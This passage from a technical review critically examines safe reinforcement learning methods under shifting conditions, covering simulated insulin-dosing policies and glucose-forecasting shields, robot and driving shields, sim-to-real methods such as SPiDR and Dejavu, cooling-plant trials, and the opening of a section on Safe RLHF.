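The simulator builds on an established family of mathematical models of how the body handles glucose and insulin. Every five minutes, the policy recommends an insulin dose and an amount of carbohydrate. Patients who have a pump also get a separate background supply of insulin, which is fixed in advance. The policy receives 14 numbers, including the glucose reading, the insulin still active in the body and the time until the next meal, but nothing about the patient's sensitivity to insulin. As a safeguard, the simulator rejects insulin doses when the glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL, requires an hour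 between doses, and allows at most eight a day.

The study covers type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one, each in children, adolescents and adults. That makes nine groups of ten simulated patients. For each group, Kwon and colleagues trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on patient 1 alone, for five million steps and with three random seeds, then tested the policies on patients 2 to 10.

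They report two clinical measures. Time in range is the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index is a standard score of how dangerous a glucose level $G$ is:

$$r=10\,\big[1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084}-5.381\big)\big]^2.$$

The score is zero at about 112 mg/dL and about 7.7 at either edge of the healthy range. It is about 18 at 54 mg/dL, the level at which low glucose counts as severe. The table gives averages over all nine groups.

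| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
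| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost 8 to 13 percentage points of time in range. The average loss was 10.4 points, or about two and a half hours a day. All seven met the study's clinical targets (time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5) on the training patient but missed both on new patients. The differences between these algorithms are too small to rank them, since results often varied by several points between seeds.

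PCPO is the exception only because it never learned to control glucose. It kept even the training patient in range for little more than a third of the time, so its performance had little room to fall on new patients. Kwon and colleagues call this a training failure. In type 1 diabetes, PCPO's rate of high-glucose events on new patients was 37%, while no other algorithm exceeded 6%.

The other policies mostly let glucose fall too low instead. On new patients, CPO's rate of low-glucose events was 12% in type 1 diabetes, 9% in type 2 with a pump and 16% in type 2 without one, while its rate of high-glucose events was at most about 2%. This may be because doses that suited patient 1 were too large for patients more sensitive to insulin. But the study doesn't report low and high events separately for the training patients, so the policies may already have tended to cause low glucose in those patients.

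### What the drop in time in range measures

The comparison has a weakness that more seeds would not fix, because the training patient in each group is always patient 1. If patient 1 is easier to treat, so that the best possible policy achieves 87% there and 77% on the others, a policy that was perfect for everyone would show the same drop as CPO. A fair test would compare each policy with one trained on the new patient, or rotate which patient is used for training, and the study does neither. The agreement between seven algorithms does little to rule out this explanation, because all of them trained on the same nine patients.

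Training on a single patient also makes the task unusually hard. Kwon and colleagues chose this setup to represent a clinic with little data, but an engineer with a simulator of 90 patients could train on most of them. The study doesn't show how much of the gap would remain after training on more patients.

Episode length can't explain the difference between the two columns. The policies were trained on one-day episodes and tested over seven days, which gave errors longer to build up, but according to the study's appendix, the results for the training patients also come from seven-day episodes.

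The original cost limit was 100 per one-day episode, which makes it hard to apply over a week. A policy with a cost of 90 a day meets the limit but accumulates 630 in a week. Kwon and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting clinical averages, which are also easier to interpret than a trained cost with many hand-set weights. However, their tables don't show whether the policies exceeded the limit they were trained under. The "violations" in the study are missed clinical targets, which no algorithm had been given as constraints.

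Most of the reward measures how much an action reduces the patient's predicted risk over the next two hours, compared with doing nothing. The cost uses nearly the same formula for risk. A policy therefore earns more mainly by keeping the patient healthy, whereas a robot in the Run task earns more by speeding. This means the problem may not be tempting, and the results are weak evidence about policies that have used up their slack to gain reward.

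The results support a narrower conclusion than the study's claim of a "structural limitation" in constrained training. Policies that controlled glucose well in one simulated patient controlled it noticeably worse in others, whichever algorithm produced them, and meeting the constraint in training did not prevent this. But the study did not include an ordinary algorithm that ignores the constraint, or policies trained on several patients, so its results cannot show whether the constraint made the drop in performance smaller, larger or neither.

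### A shield that forecasts glucose

Instead of retraining the policies, Kwon and colleagues added a shield. At each step, the shield takes the insulin doses that the policy is most likely to recommend and pairs each with every available meal size. It forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair and flags any pair whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. The shielded policy is

$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a\mid s)\propto \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{M(s,a)},$$

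where $M$ is a penalty of $-5$, $-10$ or $-15$ for a flagged action and 0 for the rest. If glucose is already below 60, the shield pushes strongly towards 15 grams of carbohydrate and against any insulin.

This makes a flagged action less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%, a penalty of $-5$ reduces the dangerous dose's probability to about 6%, and a penalty of $-10$ reduces it to 0.04%. If the shield flags every pair it has checked, the penalty shifts probability towards doses the shield hasn't checked.

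The forecasts come from a set of neural networks, each of which has learned one typical way for glucose to change. For each patient, the predictor finds the weighted combination of the networks that best fits recent data, which takes only a small least-squares calculation.

Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ during the forecast period. If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays at or above $70+\varepsilon$, it guarantees that the true level stays at or above 70 with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

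Kwon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 10 mg/dL, about twice the predictor's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL on their main forecasting test. Results in their appendix suggest that this is too small for new patients. On unseen patients, the average absolute error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes who use a pump to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1. Unless nearly all the errors for the children were underestimates, their forecasts must often have been more than 10 mg/dL too high. Fitting the weights to each patient reduced the error by only 1% to 10% compared with using the same weights for everyone with that type of diabetes.

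The guarantee also requires the forecast to be reliable in each situation, not just on average, because the shield selects actions that are forecast to be safe, and a disproportionate number of those forecasts will overestimate safety.

The shield's design leaves two further gaps in its guarantee. The shield turns its forecasts off when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there led to repeated and unnecessary corrections. That range includes mild hypoglycaemia, so the guarantee doesn't apply when the patient is already close to harm. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time, and a small chance of failure at each could add up over the 2,016 decisions in a week.

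### What the shield achieved

The table shows how the shield changed time in range for new patients, in percentage points. The number after each slash is the change in glucose variability (the standard deviation divided by the mean), where a negative number is an improvement.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 / −2.6 | +13.5 / −6.7 | +5.2 / −2.8 |
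| CUP | −0.2 / −0.7 | +4.2 / +0.5 | +3.7 / −3.9 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 / −4.3 | +3.5 / −0.4 | +5.4 / −1.5 |
| CRPO | +7.8 / −1.2 | +8.0 / 0.0 | +11.8 / −7.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 / −3.2 | +14.2 / −5.5 | +4.5 / +4.4 |
| RCPO | +6.9 / −3.9 | +12.7 / −0.8 | +0.9 / +5.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 / −0.4 | +4.1 / −0.8 | +0.7 / +5.5 |
| PCPO | −0.1 / −3.6 | +2.0 / −0.1 | +2.9 / −0.5 |

The best results were in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where the shield raised CPO's time in range to 95% and PPO-Lagrangian's to 93%. Both figures are higher than either algorithm's average on its training patients. So the shield probably does more than offset the performance lost by switching patients, and it might well have helped the training patients too.

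The shield did little for weak policies because it only adjusts the probabilities of actions that a policy already proposes. PCPO's time in range stayed below 46% in every type of diabetes.

In type 2 diabetes without a pump, three algorithms increased time in range but made glucose more variable. Kwon and colleagues attribute the variability to rescue meals, which raise glucose suddenly. The event rates fit this explanation. With TRPO-Lagrangian, the rate of low-glucose events fell from 21% to 14%, while the rate of high-glucose events rose from 0.7% to 3.6%. This may be an improvement overall, since low glucose is the more immediate danger, but time in range rose by only 0.7 points.

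Some of the gains in the table are less certain than they appear. CRPO's 11.8-point gain without a pump has a reported spread of exactly zero, so it may come from a single run. The study also tested what happens when patients ignore some of the advice, using full compliance as the baseline. In that baseline, the shield raised CPO's time in range by an average of 3.5 points across the three types of diabetes, compared with 7.8 in the table. PPO-Lagrangian's average gain was 5.6 points, compared with 8.9 in the table. The compliance test used a slightly different range of penalties, but that difference seems too small to explain such a large drop. When patients followed only half of the recommendations, PPO-Lagrangian still gained 5 points, but CRPO's gain shrank from 9.2 points to 2.9.

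It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from forecasting. Besides its forecasts, the shield has a fixed rule that discourages all but the two lowest insulin doses while glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Most of the failures on new patients involved low glucose, so this rule alone could have prevented many of them. Kwon and colleagues don't test the rule separately.

The experiments also compare the shield with a different set of fixed rules, modelled on commercial insulin pumps. These rules force a meal when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, withhold insulin when it is under 100 and falling, and force a dose when it is above 250 and little insulin is active. Not every set of cautious rules works. For PPO-Lagrangian in type 1 diabetes, the pump rules cut the rate of low glucose from 13% to 3% but raised the rate of high glucose from 2% to 14%, and time in range fell by about 5 percentage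 points.

Forecasting made the test runs take about 30 to 40 times longer. That would matter less for an insulin pump, which makes a decision every five minutes, than for a car.

### Shields that learn the new dynamics

In fast-moving robots a shield has to be cheaper, and it has to notice a change within seconds. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built one for the navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. It predicts the robot's next state as a weighted sum of learned functions,

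$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_i b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The functions $g_i$ are fixed after training. The weights $b_i$ come from the robot's most recent movements, so they change if the floor becomes slippery, for example. The policy receives these weights as input, so it can adjust its behaviour without retraining.

The shield does nothing while the robot is well clear of every hazard. When the robot gets closer, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It then subtracts an allowance for prediction error from the predicted distance to danger. A technique called adaptive conformal prediction sets this allowance from recent errors, aiming for a size that only 2% of errors exceed. If any actions still look safe, the shield picks at random among the best of them. Otherwise it takes the least bad one. The allowance therefore grows when the predictions get worse,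 whereas the diabetes shield always uses a margin of 10 mg/dL.

If the errors do stay within the allowance with probability $1-\delta$, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ accounts for steps on which the shield finds no safe action. With $\delta=0.02$ and a safe action always available, the bound is 2%, or 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. If the shield finds no safe action on 5% of steps, the bound rises to about 7%. The policies themselves trained against a cost limit of zero, so the theorem promises much less than the training asks for. It also leaves $\bar\epsilon$ free to be anything up to 1, and a robot that has skidded to the edge of a hazard may have no safe action left.

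Kwon and colleagues compared their adaptive shield with six safe reinforcement learning algorithms across four tasks and two robots. In training, gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia varied at random between 0.3 and 1.7. The tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. The other algorithms received the true values of these hidden parameters, while the adaptive shield had to infer them. Even so, the shield, combined with a training term that discourages high-cost actions, gave the best overall balance of reward and safety in the changed environments. CPO and Sauté, a method that tracks the unused part of the cost limit, also had few violations but earned less reward.

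Some of the informed algorithms produced policies that were unsafe outside the training range, even though they were trained with domain randomisation and given the true parameters. However, the extra obstacles make it impossible to say how much of the trouble came from the physics, and each method had only three training runs.

The shield was active on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task, and lengthened an episode by at most about 45%. It is much faster than the diabetes shield, probably because it looks only one or two steps ahead. Such a short lookahead would be of little use for insulin, where a dose can cause harm an hour later.

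### Shields that assume the worst

Neither of these shields can guarantee much safety if its predictions are poor. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in the predictions by learning a range for each transition probability from samples and protecting against the worst values in those ranges. It requires the policy to avoid unsafe behaviour with probability at least $1-p$.

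The shield keeps track of a risk allowance $y$, which starts at $p$. At each step, the policy chooses an action $a$ and also a new allowance $v(s')$ for each possible next state. The new allowance can't be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state. The shield accepts any random choice of $a$ and $v$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,v)}\Big[\max_{\mu\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,v(s')\Big]\le y,$$

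where $\mathcal U(s,a)$ contains all the transition probabilities consistent with the ranges. The worst-case expected allowance therefore never increases, and the total risk stays at or below $p$. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. Under some conditions, any policy that is safe throughout the uncertainty set has a counterpart that the shield permits and that earns almost the same reward. The shield is thus hardly stricter than it has to be.

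In the delivery robot example, more test data lets the shield allow the direct route more often. Suppose the permitted collision probability is 0.01, and 1,000 test trips on the direct route produce 40 collisions. The 95% confidence interval for that route's risk runs from about 0.029 to 0.054. If the engineer knows the detour is free of collisions, the shield lets the robot go direct on $0.01/0.054$, or about 18%, of its trips. With 400 collisions in 10,000 test trips, the upper end of the interval falls to 0.044 and the share of direct trips rises to 23%, close to the true optimum of 25%.

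A shield that used only the estimate would sometimes be too permissive. If the 1,000 trips happened to include only 35 collisions, the shield would allow the direct route on 29% of trips, and the true risk would be 0.0114.

Events that never occur in the samples are hard to rule out. If the engineer doesn't know that the detour is safe, the risk could still be 0.0037 after 1,000 trips without a collision. The robot may then go direct on only about 13% of trips. To rule out such unseen events, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has a known minimum probability.

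The experiments covered three small environments, each in two versions, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The robust shields met the required safety level whenever the algorithm could construct them. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield was possible. Shields built from point estimates often missed the required level with small and medium samples, though they tended to earn more reward. Each safety figure comes from only 15 episodes per run, which is too few to measure rare failures. The proof is therefore better evidence for the robust shields than the experiments are.

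The robust shield's proof applies to the environment that supplied the samples. If the floor later becomes slippery, the true probabilities may fall outside the shield's ranges, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The robust shield therefore protects against having too little data, while the adaptive shield is meant for changes after training but has a weaker guarantee. An engineer could widen the ranges to allow for future changes, but this would reduce reward, as any larger uncertainty set does. The robust shield also needs a finite model of everything relevant to safety, which would be hard to write down for a human body.

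### Environments that keep changing

A shield that learns new dynamics needs time to do so, and the environment may change again before it has finished. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, treats the speed of change as a danger in its own right. The method summarises current conditions as a list of numbers, $\hat\kappa_t$, and forecasts what they will be a short time ahead. The size of the expected change is

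$$A_t=\|\hat\kappa_{t+\Delta}-\hat\kappa_t\|.$$

It then divides $A_t$ by $C$, the largest change from which the system has reliably recovered in the past. If the ratio $\rho_t$ is above 1, a shield lowers the risk it will accept from an action, from $\tau_0$ to

$$\tau_0-\lambda\,(\rho_t-1).$$

For example, with $\tau_0=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.1$, a forecast change 50% larger than $C$ lowers the accepted risk to 0.15. The policy therefore gives up reward for extra caution only when the forecast change exceeds $C$, whereas a fixed safety margin reduces reward all the time.

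The experiments used a simulated car merging into motorway traffic. The density, speed and aggressiveness of the other vehicles varied, as did the noise in the car's observations. Tomashevskiy trained each version of the method for 20,000 steps with ten random seeds. The method reduced violations mainly shortly after the traffic changed. The shield did more to prevent the worst episodes, while a version that instead subtracted a penalty from the reward during training further reduced violations just after each change.

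The traffic changed too often to be a good test of whether the system can adapt in time. At every step, it had a 50% chance of switching to a different pattern, so a pattern lasted two steps on average. The forecasts looked ten steps ahead, and the chance of a pattern lasting that long is about one in a thousand. A driver could do little better than prepare for all the patterns at once. Conditions that lasted for minutes would be a better test.

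The method's way of calculating $C$ also seems too generous, because it takes a high or low percentile of only those past changes from which the system recovered. Suppose the system recovers from half of all changes, whatever their size, and the sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The 90th percentile of the changes it recovered from is 9, so the method would treat a change of size 9 as manageable even though the system recovers from only half of such changes. Counting the failures as well would fix this flaw, whereas a lower percentile would only make the shield more cautious.

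Slower changes are the subject of *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026). Conditions there stay fixed within an episode and change from one episode to the next. The method forecasts at least ten episodes ahead and surrounds each forecast with a region meant to contain the true conditions with a chosen probability. From this it predicts how close other vehicles are likely to come, using a pessimistic estimate instead of the average. The required clearance from another vehicle grows with the car's speed $v$:

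$$\text{clearance}=\text{distance}-(d_0+h\,v),$$

where $d_0$ is a minimum gap and $h$ sets how quickly the gap must grow. Before each move, a filter simulates many possible sequences of steering and braking. It rejects any that could leave the clearance at or below zero under conditions inside the forecast region, and if none remain it falls back on a cautious default.

This method substantially reduced collisions, both at the rates of change used in training and at new ones. It also generally worked on road layouts not used in training, including an intersection and a racetrack, while the car still made usable progress. But it assumes that conditions follow a pattern, so that past episodes help predict the next, as when traffic builds up towards rush hour. A sudden road closure would violate that assumption.

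## Tests on physical robots and operating plants

The altered environments in the previous section were all simulated. A real machine can also differ from its simulator in ways nobody has listed. To test whether a cost limit still holds on a real machine, As and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on a small race car and a four-legged robot.

### Why an average over simulators can mislead

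Robotics engineers usually prepare for the real world with domain randomisation, training one policy across many simulators with randomly drawn friction, mass or motor strength. The cost limit then applies to the average over those simulators:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J_c(\pi;\hat P_\xi)\big]\le d.$$

Suppose the delivery robot trains in simulators where the direct route's collision risk is spread evenly between 0.02 and 0.06. The average risk is 0.04, so the best policy still takes the direct route on a quarter of trips. This policy breaks the limit of 0.01 in the half of the simulators where the direct route's risk is above 0.04, but the other half brings the average down to the limit. The real robot operates in only one environment, and it breaks the limit if the direct route's risk there is above 0.04.

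Domain randomisation can also fail when every simulator is nearly right. An example from As and colleagues has two actions. Each leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 on every later step, or to a state that gives neither. In every simulator, the first action leads to the costly state with probability 0.51 and the second with 0.50, while the real probabilities are 0.52 and 0.51. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost limit of 50.49, the best policy in simulation always takes the first action, and its cost there exactly equals the limit. Its real cost is 51.48. The excess is small, but no reweighting of the simulators would reveal it, because they all err in the same direction.

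Training on a wider range of simulators may not help either. In a simulated version of the race car task, As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the resulting policies still exceeded the limit in the test environment.

### Charging for disagreement

Their method, SPiDR, keeps domain randomisation and changes only the cost. At each training step, a simulator with random parameters moves the robot as usual. The algorithm also passes the same state and action to $n$ further simulators, each with its own random parameters, and collects their predictions of the next state. It calculates the variance of the predictions for each coordinate of the state, such as a position or a joint angle, and adds these variances up to get $v(s,a)$. The policy then trains on the cost

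$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+w\,v(s,a)$$

with the original cost limit and any standard algorithm for constrained MDPs. The engineer chooses the weight $w$.

A step gets no extra penalty when the simulators agree. If four simulators place a car at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres and agree about everything else, the variance is 0.005. With a weight of 45, one of the values tried on the race car, the extra penalty for that step is 0.225.

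This penalty steers the robot away from situations where the simulators' predictions differ, which a safety margin does not do. For a simulated cart and pole, the predictions differed most when the cart pushed hard with the pole nearly upright, a position where small differences grow quickly. For a four-legged robot, the gap between predictions rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped over.

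When As and colleagues varied the number of extra simulators on three simulated tasks, eight were enough to meet the limit on all three, and even 32 slowed training only slightly.

### The race car and the Go1

The race car is a remote-controlled model that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Each collision incurs a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so faster crashes incur higher costs. The other robot, a Unitree Go1, has to follow commands to walk forwards, sideways or around a turn. It incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which any joint exceeds 75% of its permitted angle, because extreme joint movements can make the legs collide and damage the robot. On their project page, As and colleagues say that the real-world costs cover five random seeds, with several runs for each.

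| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real runs per policy | 5 | 10 |
| SPiDR's real cost | within the limit | within the limit |
| Real cost with domain randomisation alone | over the limit, 6.2 times SPiDR's | over the limit, 26.1 times SPiDR's |
| Real reward | higher with SPiDR | similar for both |

The policies trained with domain randomisation alone met the limit in simulation and exceeded it only on the real machines. Since SPiDR's costs were below the limit, the ratios in the table overstate how far the other policies exceeded it.

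The extra caution reduced reward surprisingly little. On the car it actually increased reward, because the faster policies trained without the penalty often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both kinds of policy lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot. The safety results were similar when As and colleagues repeated the Go1 experiment with PPO instead of the off-policy algorithm SAC.

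The comparison with RAMU, an existing robust method, is less informative because RAMU trained in a single simulator, without domain randomisation. Its policies followed the commands in only 12% of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's never fell. As and colleagues suspect that RAMU failed mainly because it lacked domain randomisation, and suggest that combining the two might work better.

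They also tried an ordinary safety margin on the real car, training against cost limits of 7.5 and 0. Both limits lowered the real cost, but not to the permitted level. The limit of 0 failed partly because the training algorithm never found a policy that met it, a difficulty with zero limits that Wagner and colleagues described.

Fifty runs on the Go1, ten for each of five policies, are too few to rule out rare failures. Even if the runs were independent, 50 without a fall would be consistent with a true fall rate of up to about 6%.

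The way As and colleagues choose the weight $w$ also makes the test easier. They start with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then try the largest weight in a range around that value on the real robot, and lower it until the real cost is close to the limit. For the car, they tried 45, 55, 60 and 65, as well as no penalty, and found that 45 met the limit with a good reward. So only the first deployment uses no real data. Each later reduction gives up some of the margin below the cost limit in exchange for reward, and the engineer has to decide when to stop from a few runs.

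### What the SPiDR theorem needs

As and colleagues prove that a policy trained on the penalised cost meets the limit in reality if, for every state and action, the penalty is at least as large as the mismatch term in their Wasserstein bound. Their practical method uses disagreement in place of that term, and they call this "a good heuristic" in a conference presentation.

Their appendix gives conditions under which the stand-in works. With high probability, the largest Wasserstein distance between a simulator and reality is at most

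$$C_1\,v(s,a)+C_2\,\varepsilon+\sqrt{C_3/n}+C_4/n.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far reality can be from the mixture of all the simulators. Running more simulators shrinks the last two terms but leaves $C_2\varepsilon$ unchanged, and an engineer has to assume a value for $\varepsilon$. The result also requires the predictions to have some minimum spread everywhere, and $C_1$ grows as that minimum falls. The bound is therefore weakest where the simulators nearly agree, and an error they all share would go unnoticed there.

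The example with two actions shows the problem. All its simulators have the same transition probabilities, so the variance comes from chance in the next state, not from differences between the simulators. That variance is slightly lower for the first action, which breaks the limit in reality.

Disagreement among simulators sometimes protects even against an error they all share. In one experiment, As and colleagues trained policies for a simulated race car without modelling tyre forces, then tested them in a simulator that included those forces. Of the four methods compared, only SPiDR met the limit. Perhaps the training simulators disagreed most at high speed, where tyre forces also matter most, so the penalty for disagreement kept the car from going too fast. The penalty would not slow the car for a slippery patch of floor that none of the simulators contained.

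### Testing each new policy before it runs

A deployed system may receive many new policies over its life, and each one adds a risk of breaking the limit. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, propose a test called Dejavu to run on each new policy before it controls the real system. The test uses only data that the current, safe policy has already collected on that system. So far they have tried it only in simulation, with a second simulator in place of the real environment.

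The test reweights the old policy's runs so that they represent the new policy. Suppose the delivery robot now takes the direct route on 10% of trips, and a new policy would take it on 20%. Each recorded direct trip then counts $0.2/0.1=2$ times, and each detour $0.8/0.9\approx 0.89$ times. If the real risk on the direct route is 0.06, the robot now has collisions on 0.6% of trips, and the reweighted estimate for the new policy is 1.2%. With enough data the test would reject that policy, even if a simulator with a risk of 0.04 predicted a collision rate of 0.8%, within the limit of 1%. A bad simulator can therefore waste data on testing poor candidates, but it can't make an unsafe policy more likely to pass.

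In a longer task, a run's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. A ratio of 1.05 on each of 200 steps gives a weight of about 17,000, so a single run could dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess therefore keep each new policy close to the old one and cap the weights. Their proof assumes that no weight reaches the cap. If some do, the estimated cost may be too low.

The test calculates an upper confidence bound on the cost that remains valid however often the operator checks it, so the operator can stop as soon as the bound falls below the limit. To cover an endless series of tests, Tangri and Calliess divide a total error probability $\alpha$ among them. In the simplest version, successive tests receive

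$$\frac{\alpha}{2},\ \frac{\alpha}{6},\ \frac{\alpha}{12},\ \dots$$

which add up to $\alpha$. Dejavu also lets a successful test pass its share on to later ones. In the experiments, the chance that any deployed policy would ever exceed the limit was at most 10%, including a 2.5% chance that the first policy was already unsafe.

This kind of test conflicts with the goal of using the whole cost limit. When the estimates are noisy, halving a policy's slack roughly quadruples the number of runs it needs to pass. A policy with no slack passes with a probability no higher than the test's share of $\alpha$. The exact optimum of a tempting problem has no slack, so the test is designed to reject it.

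Tangri and Calliess compared four methods on a running task with a speed limit, a navigation task and a small grid world, with 20 seeds each. They deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic. Dejavu stayed within its permitted error rate and earned more reward than the other safe methods. SPiDR was also safe but earned less, and its penalty needed tuning for each environment. CPO, which trained directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but often broke the limit. An older testing method was safe but hardly improved on the first policy.

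However, SPiDR used no data from the real environment, while Dejavu could use up to 10 million steps on each of the two robot tasks. A robot that acts 50 times a second would need about 56 hours to collect that much data. Like the robust shield's proof, the guarantee assumes that the real dynamics never change.

### A policy with a controller underneath

Engineers often train a policy on a simplified model and leave the details to a conventional low-level controller. For a drone, the policy might choose a tilt while the controller runs the motors to achieve it. In the simplified model, the drone reaches the chosen tilt at once. A real drone takes time to tilt and may drift into an unsafe area in the meantime.

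In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) calculate how much safety this lag can cost. If the policy stays safe in the simplified model with probability at least $1-\delta$, it stays safe in the full system with probability at least

$$1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta D).$$

Here $e_0$ is the initial tracking error, $\alpha$ is the fraction of the error that remains after each step, and $\beta$ is how much a change of command adds to the error. $D$ is the total expected change in the commands over the run, and $L$ is how strongly an error in tilt affects the drone's movement. An engineer can therefore improve the guarantee with a better controller or with a policy that changes its commands less.

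The guarantee weakens quickly over long runs because $D$ is the sum of the changes at each step. With $\delta=0.025$, $L=0.1$, $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ and no initial error, the safety probability is at least 0.875 when $D=1$. If the command changes by 0.1 on each of 200 steps, $D$ is 20 and the bound is below zero.

Rabiei and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions, not on hardware. The drone had to reach a goal on the edge of the safe region. They tried controllers of varying speed and damping, each from 100 starting conditions. Failures occurred only with controllers that were both slow and poorly damped, which also had the largest tracking errors.

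This supports the general idea, but the experiment doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires the expected number of unsafe steps in a run to be at most $\delta$, while the training limited the average number per step, which would allow about five unsafe steps in a run of 200. The drone's equations also contain no random noise, so even a tiny error in tilt gives a total variation of 1, and so no finite $L$ exists.

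### Cooling plants

Records from industrial plants show how well constraints hold when the real environment changes during operation. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two live trials by DeepMind and Google with Trane, a provider of building-management systems. The learning system controlled the cooling plant of a university campus in one trial, and in the other the plant of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It learned from the plants' own data because no accurate simulator was available.

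Every five minutes, the system read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. It could guarantee meeting the 59 constraints on the settings themselves, but had to predict whether it would meet another 24 on later measurements. It sampled about 100,000 combinations of settings and used several neural networks to forecast their effects. Like Wu and colleagues' cost estimates, these forecasts were more pessimistic where the networks disagreed. The system discarded any combination whose pessimistic forecast broke a limit, and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. If none remained, it handed control back to the plant's rule-based controller, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*.

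Luo and colleagues considered penalizing violations, as a Lagrangian method does, but found it very hard to get specific values for the penalty. Some of the limits were so tight that the rule-based controller broke them too, and Luo and colleagues revised these with Trane.

At each site, the learned system and the rule-based controller alternated daily for three months. In hours with similar weather and demand, the learned system used 9% less energy than the rule-based controller on the campus and 13% less in the other building. It satisfied the 24 predicted constraints "most of the time", about as often as the rule-based controller did. The detailed constraint results are averages over one of the two trials, so they don't show how long individual violations lasted.

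The plants changed in several ways that a fixed simulator wouldn't reproduce. Dirt and mineral deposits gradually make a chiller less efficient, and cleaning restores its efficiency at once. Temperature sensors drift, then jump when someone recalibrates them. Engineers also made several changes during the live experiments to the software that carries out the system's commands. Daily retraining helped the system keep up, but each day produced only about 300 new samples. The averages don't show whether violations were more common just after a change.

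The rule-based controller had also used many of the same settings throughout the old data, so the networks often learned to ignore the settings. A network that ignores them forecasts the same temperatures for every choice, so the safety check would reject every choice or none. Luo and colleagues caught this by comparing the networks' forecasts with what cooling engineers expected. Dejavu would have trouble with the same data, because its reweighting works only if the old policy sometimes takes the actions that the new one prefers. Its 10 million steps would also take about 95 years at one decision every five minutes.

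There is little published evidence from operating plants. The March 2026 survey bases its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling on these two trials, which it describes as field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed use unless a public primary source shows that reinforcement learning controls them. Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the one used there, but that doesn't show how often the data centres exceeded their limits.

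Two short trials also provide little evidence about rare failures. Because the controllers alternated daily, the learned system ran the plants for only about three months in total. A serious failure that happens once in ten years of operation would have had about a 2.5% chance of occurring in that time.

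## Experiments with language models trained under a safety constraint

No instrument measures the harm in a language model's answer the way a sensor measures temperature in a cooling plant, so researchers train another model to score it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) began this line of work by adding a limit on this score to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fine-tuning a language model on people's judgements of its answers.

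### A limit on average harm

In this setting the state is a prompt $x$, the action is a complete answer $y$, and the policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the language model. Crowdworkers rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. They also label each answer as harmful or harmless, using 14 categories of harm. A reward model learns to predict the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learns to predict the harm rankings and labels. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. The problem is then

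$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le d,$$

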